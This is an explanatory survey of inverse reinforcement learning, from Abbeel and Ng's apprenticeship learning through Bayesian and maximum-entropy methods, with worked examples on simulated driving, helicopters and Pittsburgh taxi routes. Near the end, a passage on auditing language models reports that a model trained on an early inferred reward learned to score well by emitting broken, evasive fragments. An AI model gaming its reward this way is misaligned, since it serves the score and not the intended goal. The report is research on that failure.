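Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on grids of 128 by 128 cells, where 30 per cent of actions failed and moved the agent at random. They divided each grid into 64 square regions and used one feature per region. About a tenth of the regions had a positive reward, and the expert's policy was optimal. The projection version of the algorithm converged slightly faster than the other version.

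They then varied the number of recorded trips and compared the algorithm with three forms of direct copying. One repeated the expert's action in any cell she had visited on a recorded trip and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, either her most frequent action there or her mixture of actions. The IRL algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few trips, far fewer than the other methods needed. The region rules were too coarse to ever reach that level. The IRL algorithm needed even fewer trips when it was given the regions that carried a reward in advance.

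The test favored the algorithm in some respects. The true reward was an exact weighted sum of the features, and the learner could plan with a correct model of the grid, which the copying methods did not use. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy in the final collection, but picking it out requires the true reward, which a real user would not have.

The second experiment used a simulated highway. The learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Because its speed is fixed, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features represent the car's lateral position, and the other ten represent the distance to the nearest car in its lane. Either Abbeel or Ng demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. For each style, they ran the algorithm for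 30 rounds and chose a policy by inspection.

The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right. The "nasty" one hits as many cars as possible. A third drives in the middle lane and ignores everyone else. The other two keep to the right-hand side, one leaving the road to avoid cars and the other returning to it to hit them. For the first three, Abbeel and Ng reported these shares of time and learned weights, among others:

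| Style | | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Teacher | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 |
| | Learner | 0.0001 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 |
| | Weight | −0.0767 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 |
| Nasty | Teacher | 0.1167 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 |
| | Learner | 0.1332 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 |
| | Weight | 0.2340 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 |
| Middle lane | Teacher | 0.0600 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 |
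| | Learner | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0000 |
| | Weight | 0.0094 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learner reproduced the style in every case. With no true reward to score it by, they relied on their own impression, the videos and figures like these. The match is loose in places. For example, the nasty learner spends much less time in the middle lane than its teacher. The learned weights mostly make sense, but those for the third driver penalise the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left, although that driver had no stated preference between the two. This error did not affect the driving, because the learner stayed in the middle lane throughout.

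The algorithm copied the nasty driver as readily as the nice one, and the nasty learner spent slightly more of its time in collisions than its teacher did. This is consistent with the guarantee, because performance is measured by the teacher's reward, which in this case favors collisions.

### The reward as a classifier

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the algorithm as a form of imitation in his blog post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. In his description, step 2 produces a classifier that distinguishes the human expert from every policy the learner has tried. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that the classifier classifies as the human. Abbeel and Ng called this classifier a reward function. Christiano thought both names were reasonable but preferred "classifier" because it is less loaded.

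The two-lane example fits this reading. The weights (−0.5, 0.5) correctly distinguish the driver from a car that is always in the left lane, since she spends less time on the left and more on the right, but they are a false description of what she wants. Once the learner matches her, no weights separate the two, and the last set shows only how the learner differed from her one round earlier.

Christiano also saw that the method can fail when the learner is less able than the expert. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the program cannot learn to do. The classifier may learn that any player who collects a star is human. A program rewarded for stars may then finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the person. Abbeel and Ng's proof excludes this case because it assumes that the learner can find the best policy for any weights. Christiano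 proposed that the person inspect the classifier and stop collecting stars, so that the next classifier has to use some other difference. In *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control*, Chen, Monfort and Ziebart instead built differences in ability into the learning problem and treated explaining the demonstrator's behaviour and imitating it as separate tasks.

Christiano concluded that the framework can never do better than the expert and will reproduce "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. A driver who brakes too late will teach late braking, if the features capture it. This is true of a mixture that matches the expert, but a single policy from the collection can be better than the expert. If only the right lane had value, the policy that always drives there would get twice the expert's reward. A designer who picked that policy by inspection would have improved on the expert,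 but by using the designer's own idea of good driving.

He thought imitation could go beyond human ability, because the people giving demonstrations could use AI systems. He was more concerned that imitating someone is often harder than reaching the same goal another way.

### Doing better than the teacher

Syed and Schapire had already identified this limit in the mathematics in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). Abbeel and Ng's bound is two-sided, so an apprentice that matches its teacher will do almost as well and "also almost as badly". Syed and Schapire removed the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows the sign of every feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. They could then arrange the features so that more is always better, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

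They then treated learning as a game between two players. The apprentice chooses a policy, possibly a mixture, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst in comparison with the expert:

v = max over policies ψ of min over weights w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

The apprentice can always guarantee a payoff of at least zero. For any fixed weights, the optimal policy is at least as good as the expert's, and von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the apprentice can guarantee the same result when it has to choose first. Sometimes it can guarantee more. Suppose the two features are speed and distance from other cars, the expert achieves (0.5, 0.5), and another policy achieves (0.7, 0.6). That policy is better by at least 0.1 under any weights the opponent may choose, but the projection method would still aim for (0.5, 0.5).

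Their algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then lowers each feature's weight more the better that policy did on it relative to the expert, so the features on which the policy lags count for more in the next round. At the end, it mixes all the policies equally. The number of rounds grows with log k instead of k log k. Their bound on the number of demonstrations also grows only with log k, and they believed the same improvement applied to the projection method.

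Syed and Schapire compared the two algorithms in a driving simulator with three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast teacher | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad teacher | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
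| Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, no teacher | Medium | 0 | 0 |

After watching the bad teacher, who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, the apprentice drove safely at medium speed. The apprentice did equally well with no teacher at all, so in this case the improvement came from the designer's knowledge that crashes are bad. The fast teacher contributed more, because the apprentice kept her speed and halved her collisions. Syed and Schapire also showed that a designer who doesn't know whether each feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. Then v is always zero, and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert.

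### Helicopters

Abbeel and Ng's group also used apprenticeship learning on real machines. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) inferred the trade-offs between driving objectives from a few demonstrated trajectories and applied the result to a robotic car in a parking lot (*Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*). The group's most ambitious work was on radio-controlled helicopters.

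In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used a reward with 24 features, including squared errors in the helicopter's state and squared changes in the controls. They recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 algorithm to find the weights, but flying with the weights it generated along the way was often unsafe. The two-lane example suggests that this happened because each round produces the best policy for a reward that exaggerates the current difference from the expert. The policy that never entered the left lane was a harmless result of the same exaggeration. Only the final mixture, or a well-chosen policy from the collection, has any guarantee.

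They therefore adjusted the weights by hand, but kept the method's underlying idea by raising or lowering the weights of the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For example, the helicopter oscillated when the first controller flew flips but not when the pilot did, so they increased the penalty for sudden changes in the controls. The helicopter flew continuous flips and rolls, as well as "funnels", which are steeply pitched sideways circles with the tail or nose towards the centre. In a tail-in funnel, it kept its typical position error to 1.5 metres over twelve circuits. Expert pilots could hold that standard for one or two circuits at most.

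In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) changed what the machine learned from the pilot. They collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre, kept the best five or so, and treated each as a noisy attempt at the same intended trajectory. Their program estimated that trajectory and how far each demonstration ran ahead of or behind it. Simply averaging the demonstrations could have produced a path that no helicopter can fly. The researchers could also add the kind of advice a novice pilot gets, such as to stay in one place during a flip.

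The reward then penalised distance from the intended trajectory, and quite a wide range of such rewards worked. Atkeson and Schaal had used a reward of this kind for their robot arm. It suits an aerobatic routine because the routine, unlike highway traffic, is the same each time. On its first attempt at one airshow, the helicopter had a typical position error of 3.29 metres, which fell to 1.75 metres after the program used data from the helicopter's own flights to improve its model. The pilot agreed that the program flew the helicopter better than he had in his demonstrations.

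This is a second way to surpass a teacher, and it also partly separates the teacher's mistakes from what the teacher values. It depends on the pilot making different mistakes each time. If he had drifted in the same way in every demonstration, the program could not have distinguished the drift from his intention, except where someone had specified what the manoeuvre should look like.

### What the change of aim costs

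Abbeel and Ng made the problem solvable with data by trying to match the expert instead of recovering the reward. No amount of behaviour in one environment determines the reward, but a finite number of demonstrations is enough to match the expert, who need not be perfect. Little is lost by not recovering the reward when the task is fixed, the features are well chosen and the teacher is good.

The two aims also call for different evidence. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a learner that can choose which demonstrations to request. Once an apprentice has determined that one action is better than another in some state, more information about the rewards there may not help it, though it may still help a learner trying to recover the reward.

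Abbeel and Ng justified learning a reward partly on the grounds that it would transfer to new environments, but their guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert drove. Suppose road works close the right lane in the two-lane example, and the car can either use the left lane or stop on the verge, where both features are zero. A driver who values each lane at 0.5 would take the left lane. Under the learned weights the left lane is worth −0.5 and the verge 0, so a planner that used them would stop on the verge.

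## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, 2007: a distribution over rewards

The planner wrongly stops on the verge because it treats a single set of weights as the driver's reward. Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping every candidate reward and giving each a probability, which the observer revises as the expert acts.

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses an example with four states, s₀ to s₃, to show why an expert's behaviour holds too little information to identify a single reward function. The expert's policy keeps returning to s₁, where her usual action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. She may value s₁ itself, or she may go there for the chance of reaching s₂ or s₃. Because the same action can lead to all three states, we learn little about which one she values by seeing her take it again.

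### From a prior to a posterior

The observer starts with a prior, P(R), over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir suggested different priors for different problems. A uniform prior makes all rewards between −R_max and R_max equally likely. Gaussian and Laplacian priors peak at zero, which suits problems where most states have little or no reward. For planning problems with a few goals, they proposed a beta distribution with peaks at the lowest and highest rewards.

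The observer also needs a likelihood, the probability of the expert's actions under each candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the expert tries to maximise her total reward, does not experiment, and follows the same policy throughout. They then used the Boltzmann model, as Cao and colleagues later did, with α standing for 1/τ:

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ\*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(αQ\*(s, b, R))

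Q\*(s, a, R) is the value, under reward R, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The sum covers every action b open to the expert. Under this model, she makes mistakes that lose little value more often than mistakes that lose a lot. α is the observer's confidence in her ability to choose well. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows her choices approach those of the infallible expert in Ng and Russell's paper.

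Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each reward after the observer has seen k actions:

P(R | s₁, a₁, …, s_k, a_k) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(a_k | s_k, R)

In a simple example, only two rewards are possible, and both are equally likely at first. Action a is worth one unit more than action b under the first reward and one unit less under the second. The expert chooses action a three times. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the first reward by e^α, so after three choices the odds are e^(3α) to 1.

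| α | Chance of choosing the better action | Posterior for the reward favouring a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The same three choices can nearly settle the question or leave it almost open, depending on the level of skill, α, that the observer assumes the expert has. The observer can't infer α from behaviour alone either, because the formula depends only on α multiplied by Q\*. An expert with α = 1 who stands to gain one unit behaves exactly like an expert with α = 0.1 who stands to gain ten. Ramachandran and Amir treated α as a fixed parameter.

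An observer who assumes the wrong α can become confident in the wrong reward. Suppose the driver behind the truck has a collision reward of either −20 or −150, and the observer considers both equally likely. In heavy traffic, staying is better than changing lanes by 0.9 under the first reward and by 59.4 under the second. An observer who assumes α = 1 expects a driver with a reward of −20 to change lanes 29 per cent of the time. If she stays ten times in a row, this observer lowers the probability of −20 to 3 per cent. But she may have a reward of −20 and never make mistakes, in which case the observer has mistaken her skill for a greater dislike of crashes. After the same ten choices, an observer who assumes α = 10 would still put the probability of −20 at about 50 per cent.

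The model also allows for random mistakes but not consistent ones, such as always braking too late. Researchers studying biased human behaviour later took up this problem.

### Walking through the rewards

The posterior is too complicated to average with a formula, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from it. Their program, PolicyWalk, wanders through the possible rewards in such a way that, in the long run, it spends time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard family of sampling methods. It works as follows:

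1. Pick a random reward vector on a grid and compute its best policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward vector at random.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one for the new reward. If it isn't, update it with a few steps of ordinary planning.
4. Move to the new reward with probability min(1, P(new)/P(old)), where P is the posterior probability. Otherwise stay at the old one. In either case, go back to step 2.

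Step 3 saves computation because a small change in the reward usually changes the best policy only slightly. Step 4 uses only a ratio, so the program never has to add up the probabilities of all rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior and N states, the walk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps. The proof requires every reward to be at most about 1/N in size. They did not consider this a real restriction, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this rescaling does change the likelihood, and therefore the posterior. Dividing every reward by N has the same effect as dividing α by N. Without the rescaling, the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of rewards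 to be learned.

Someone who needs a single estimate can report the mean of the posterior, which minimises the expected squared error, or the most probable reward. Ramachandran and Amir stated that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, provided the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. They omitted the proof, but the L1 penalty comes from the logarithm of the prior, which is a constant minus |R(s)|/2σ for each state, where σ sets the width of the prior. Maximising the posterior therefore penalises the absolute size of each reward, as Ng and Russell's λ does. A narrower prior penalises it more, so choosing λ amounts to assuming how large the expert's rewards are likely to be.

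Ramachandran and Amir preferred the mean because, when a posterior has several peaks, the highest may represent the rest of the distribution poorly. The mean could also mislead in the four-state example by giving s₁, s₂ and s₃ a moderate reward each, which matches none of the three explanations.

### Random worlds and dungeons

To test the method, Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution. Two imperfect agents provided the demonstrations. One learned by trial and error, at a rate that kept it close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other planned slightly fewer steps ahead than the task called for. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian method recovered the true rewards substantially more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost much less value.

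Neither agent was built to follow the Boltzmann model, so the method tolerates some error in its model of the expert's mistakes. But the comparison gave the method an advantage, because Ng and Russell had designed their algorithm for an expert who makes no mistakes. In a 16-state world, Ramachandran and Amir also compared the sampled rewards with the generated rewards that had produced the same trajectory, and the two distributions looked very similar.

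They tested a more informative prior on adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A state records the agent's position and facts such as whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in only one such fact often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has picked up the treasure chest, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. Ramachandran and Amir expressed this with an Ising prior, which they borrowed from the physics of magnets:

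P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum covers neighbouring pairs of states. A negative J makes rewards more probable when neighbours agree, and H shifts all rewards up or down. The estimates were significantly closer to the true rewards with this prior than with a uniform or Gaussian one. The improvement came from the researchers' knowledge of how such games work, which the demonstrations did not contain.

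A prior matters most where behaviour is uninformative. If two rewards predict the same choices in every state, each observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so no amount of data changes the relative odds set by the prior.

### One policy for many rewards

A learner that has a distribution over rewards must still choose what to do. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the mean reward. The proof uses the formula for the value of a policy from Ng and Russell's paper, which is linear in the reward. For a fixed policy π and starting state s, there is a list of numbers w(s, π) such that

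V^π(s, R) = w(s, π) · R, and so E[V^π(s, R)] = w(s, π) · E[R]

The expected value of any policy under the uncertain reward is thus its value under the mean reward, and the same policy maximises both. The best value achievable with full knowledge of R doesn't depend on π, so maximising expected value also minimises the expected shortfall. (Ramachandran and Amir claimed the same for other ways of combining losses across states, such as taking the largest. Their proof establishes it only for losses that are added up.)

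In thin traffic, changing lanes is worth 17.02 if the driver's collision reward is −20 and 5.32 if it is −150, while staying is worth 10 either way. If both rewards are equally likely, changing is worth 11.17 on average, so the learner changes lanes. A learner certain that the collision reward was −85, the mean, would calculate the same value and also change lanes. The observer who assumed α = 1 and gave −20 only a 3 per cent chance has a mean of about −146, and so stays behind the truck.

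If the learner can find out nothing more, only the average reward affects its decision, so it may go ahead even when there is a 50 per cent chance that the driver would object. If it could ask first and get a free, immediate answer, its expected value would rise by 2.34 to (17.02 + 10)/2 = 13.51. The gain comes from the spread of the distribution, so a learner certain of −85 would have no reason to ask. In later work on safe AI, Russell and others argued that the same kind of uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer to people.

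### Choosing what to ask

Lopes and colleagues built a learner that chooses a state and asks the expert what she would do there. Asking where the reward is most uncertain can waste questions. If only one action is available in a state, the learner gains no information from the expert's answer, however little it knows about her reward.

Their learner therefore looks for states where the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour. It samples rewards from the posterior, computes the policy for each, and records how often each policy takes each action in each state. It then uses entropy to measure how widely these frequencies spread, and asks the expert about the state with the largest average spread. It adds the expert's answer to its observations and recomputes the posterior.

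In one test, an agent moved left or right along a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1 and had to find the peak of a quadratic reward at 0.15. The first demonstrations covered only three positions at each end, so the peak could have been anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8. The learner queried 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, in that order, narrowing the range much like a binary search. By the next round, it had the correct policy at every position.

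On a 15 by 15 grid with one goal in an unknown place, asking in this way needed about a third as many demonstrations as choosing states at random. Lopes and colleagues found no apparent advantage on a 10 by 10 grid where every cell had its own independent reward. When there is only one goal, an answer about one cell helps locate it and so narrows down the right action everywhere. An answer gives little information about other cells when the prior treats their rewards as independent.

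The sampling method also required a lot of computation. On a grid with 100 states, it had to sample about 12,000 rewards and solve a planning problem for each. Lopes and colleagues reduced this to about 70 planning problems by climbing to a nearby peak of the posterior and sampling only around it. This approximation is risky when the posterior has several peaks, as in the four-state example, because the learner may never find the others and so never ask about them.

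### Planning backwards

The cost arises because each proposed reward must go through planning before one can calculate how likely the expert's actions were. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the order. Their program, ValueWalk, proposes the action values Q and works out the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

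This takes a subtraction instead of a search for the best policy. On the two-lane road, for instance, the left lane is worth 20 and leads only to itself, so its reward must be 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2. The Q-values give the likelihood, the rewards give the prior, and a correction term accounts for sampling one in place of the other. Because the calculation is simple, the program can also compute the slope of the posterior and use it to make longer, better-aimed jumps. Bajgar and colleagues added such jumps to PolicyWalk as well, and measured the seconds needed for each effectively independent sample:

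| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with better jumps | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

In the nine-state grid, the expert started in one corner, avoided a trap worth −30 and finished at a goal worth 10. The posterior included positive rewards for the goal, but also mildly negative ones, since the expert might have gone there to escape something worse. In the samples, the goal's reward was negative only when other states' rewards were negative too. A single estimate, or even a separate error bar for each state, would not reveal this connection.

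ValueWalk also works when states are continuous, as in balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. It took between 2 and 19 hours on these tasks, while AVRIL, a 2021 method that fits a distribution of a chosen shape, took 1 to 5 minutes. But ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to reach the expert's level. On the nine-state grid, AVRIL's posterior was far too narrow and made the true rewards of the trap and the goal extremely unlikely. The comparison was unfair because AVRIL had no model of the grid, but Bajgar and colleagues attributed the narrowness to AVRIL's use of a single estimate of the Q-values.

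Such errors matter when a learner uses its uncertainty to choose questions. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports trying the 2021 method and finding its uncertainty estimates unreliable for that purpose. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches by fitting a distribution of a chosen shape to the Q-values, which yields a distribution over rewards with little extra computation.

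### Uncertain rewards for language models

In RLHF for language models, the score usually comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's comparisons of two answers. Most reward models return one number for each answer without indicating how reliable it is. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating that reliability, including groups of separately trained predictors and a Bayesian version of the network's last layer. The Bayesian layer starts with a Gaussian prior over its weights and approximates the posterior with another Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights. It scored highest in most but not all settings, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method.

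One use for this uncertainty is choosing what to ask people, as Lopes and colleagues intended. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies a similar approximation to a final layer of about 512 parameters and uses the result to decide which comparisons to show people.

Another is checking what a model has learned. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied Bayesian IRL to language models they had trained to produce less toxic text. They treated each trained model as the expert, paired its outputs with those of the original model, and inferred a reward under the Boltzmann model with a fixed α. The posterior narrowed over five rounds of data, and its uncertainty rose for text unlike the training examples. They then trained the original model on the inferred reward. When that reward came from only one round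 of data, the model learned to score well by producing broken, evasive fragments. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, an automatic toxicity classifier.

The training used only the mean of the posterior, which is the best choice under the 2007 theorem for a learner that cannot ask questions. The uncertainty let the auditors see when the reward was not yet fit to use. A narrow posterior is only partly reassuring, though, because overestimating α can also produce one.

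A designer who wants uncertainty to affect training directly has to aim for something other than the highest average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived a cautious rule for this. If the possible scores for an answer follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the rule replaces them with

μ − σ²/(2β)

where a smaller β means more caution. With β = 1, an answer with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 4 counts as 0.5, and loses to an answer with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5, which counts as 1.75. As β grows, the rule approaches the plain mean. Hahami and colleagues also showed that a different derivation from the same distribution adds the variance term instead of subtracting it, so caution is a choice by the designer and does not follow from the probabilities.

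They did not test the rule by training a model, and *RewardUQ* also leaves out reinforcement learning. Both say such methods need calibration, the match between stated and actual reliability. If a reward model is wrong about an answer but gives a small variance, the cautious rule will hardly lower the score.

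## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, 2008: learning from imperfect drivers

Ramachandran and Amir allowed for an expert who makes mistakes, but they modelled those mistakes one action at a time. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled whole routes instead. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University and wanted to predict how real drivers get around Pittsburgh. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), their companion paper on the same drivers, cites an earlier study of 102 motorists in which only 35 per cent of 2,517 routes were the fastest available, according to a commercial route planner.

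### Two ambiguities

Ziebart and colleagues thought earlier work had left two problems unresolved. First, as Ng and Russell had shown, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Second, Abbeel and Ng's method only requires the learner to match the expert's feature totals. Many different mixtures of policies can do this, and the method gives no reason to prefer one of them.

The second problem can lead a model to predict very strange driving. Suppose someone covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues point out that a model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, then drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

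Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich proposed in 2006, does give a single answer. It picks the reward under which the demonstrated behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin. If the expert is imperfect, there may be no single set of reward weights under which everything she did scores best.

Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957. The principle is to choose the most evenly spread distribution that fits the evidence, so that it contains no preferences beyond those needed to fit it. Here the evidence is the driver's feature totals.

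### A distribution over routes

Let ζ stand for a path, f_ζ for the list of its feature totals, and f̃ for the average of those lists over the recorded trips. The problem is then to

maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

where each sum runs over all paths. The first constraint is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition. The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, here a list θ for the features and a number η for the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

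−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + η = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f_ζ)

The multipliers θ act as reward weights. Two paths with the same total reward are equally likely, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Every path has a nonzero probability, whereas a mixture of optimal policies may give zero probability to a route that the driver actually took.

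The size of the weights plays the same role as the constant α in the Boltzmann model, so here too the fitted weights can be the same for a careful driver with mild preferences and a careless one with strong preferences.

The 2008 model assigns probabilities to paths, although *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes the method as finding a distribution over reward functions. The method returns one set of reward weights and does not show which others might have fitted nearly as well, so it does not represent uncertainty about the reward as the Bayesian method does.

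### Fitting the weights

Maximising entropy under these constraints gives the same weights as maximising the probability of the recorded trips. The average log probability of a trip is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its slope is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

The gradient used to adjust the weights is the observed feature totals minus the totals the model expects. If the drivers cross 12 bridges and the model expects 15, the weight on bridges goes down. When the outcome of every action is certain, the search can't get stuck at a local peak that isn't the best solution. At the solution the totals match, so the model earns the same expected reward as the drivers whatever their true weights are, which is Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

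The second term is a sum over every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Two sweeps through the road network make it manageable. The companion paper gives them in their simplest form, rewritten here with r(a) for the reward of road a, which leads from junction s to junction s′:

1. *Backward pass.* Set Z = 1 at the destination. Working back from it, compute Z_s = Σ exp(r(a)) Z_s′ over the roads leaving s. This adds up exp(reward) over all ways of finishing the trip from s.
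2. *Forward pass.* Set Z′ = 1 at the start. Working forwards, compute Z′ at each junction by adding Z′_s exp(r(a)) over the roads that enter it. This adds up exp(reward) over all ways of getting there.
3. *Combination.* The expected number of times the driver uses road a is Z′_s exp(r(a)) Z_s′ / Z_start.

The algorithm multiplies each road's features by that road's expected use and adds up the results to get the model's feature totals. Because roads can form loops, it repeats the passes for a fixed number of iterations.

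### Three routes from A to B

Ziebart and colleagues used a small example to show how their model differs from one that chooses action by action. Three routes lead from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and split at junction J, while route 3 is separate throughout. All three have the same total reward.

Suppose each route has a reward of −2, and routes 1 and 2 have half of theirs on the road they share before J. The backward pass gives Z_J = 2e⁻¹ = 0.736 and Z_A = 3e⁻² = 0.406, and the forward pass gives Z′_J = e⁻¹ = 0.368. The expected use of the shared road is 0.368 × 0.736 / 0.406, or two thirds. Each road beyond J has an expected use of one third, so each route has a probability of one third.

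Under the action-by-action rule that Ramachandran and Amir used, the driver at A compares only the best outcome that can follow each first move. Both moves lead to −2 at best, so each has a probability of 50 per cent. One move leads to J, where the driver chooses between routes 1 and 2 with equal probability, so those routes have 25 per cent each and route 3 has 50 per cent. On the way back, if the three roads leave B separately, the same rule gives each route a probability of one third.

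Choosing action by action can even make the best route less likely than a worse one. Suppose route 1 is better than the others by 0.4. Action-by-action choice gives route 1 a probability of 36 per cent and route 3 a probability of 40 per cent, while the path model gives them 43 and 29 per cent. Options that branch late compete only with their neighbours, so the layout of the network affects the probabilities. Researchers who label text and other sequences call this *label bias*.

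This can lead an observer who is inferring a reward to mistake the shape of the map for a preference. If a driver is indifferent between the three routes and takes each a third of the time, two thirds of her trips go towards J. An observer who assumes action-by-action choice with α = 1 would conclude that the best route towards J is better than the other route by log 2, or 0.69.

Counting paths also has a drawback. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they go round, most drivers would consider them one route, but the model still gives them a combined two thirds of the probability. Which model describes drivers better is therefore an empirical question.

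### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues put GPS loggers in the cabs of 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks and recorded more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The drivers' experience ranged from one month to 40 years. The researchers modeled the road network as over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, with 900,000 possible transitions between them.

A program fitted the GPS points to the map and split them at long stops into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy, Ziebart and colleagues trained the model on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the remaining 7,403. They described each route by 22 features, including its mileage by road type, speed category and number of lanes, and its number of left, right and sharp turns. To save time, they summed over a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of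 all possible ones.

Given the start and end of a test trip, each model had to predict the route:

| Model | Distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-by-action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-by-action, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
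| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model's lead was statistically significant on every measure, but it matched only about one percentage point more of the distance than the best alternative. The action-by-action model achieved about five sixths of the same gain over the fastest-route rule. The difference in the last column is larger. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum-entropy model typically gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability that the action-by-action model did. That matters for a device that has to weigh several possible routes, such as one that warns a driver of hazards she might be heading for.

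The method produced one set of costs for all the drivers. Ziebart and colleagues converted these costs into seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, which gave a time for each kind of turn and for a mile of each type of road. Each additional road segment added 1.4 seconds, which discouraged routes made up of many short roads. They wanted the costs for prediction and route advice, and had no true reward to compare them with.

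The same sums can be used to guess where a driver is going. After she has driven from A to B, the probability of each destination is

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination)

If her route would be a wasteful way of reaching the eastern suburbs, the ratio is small for destinations there and their probability drops.

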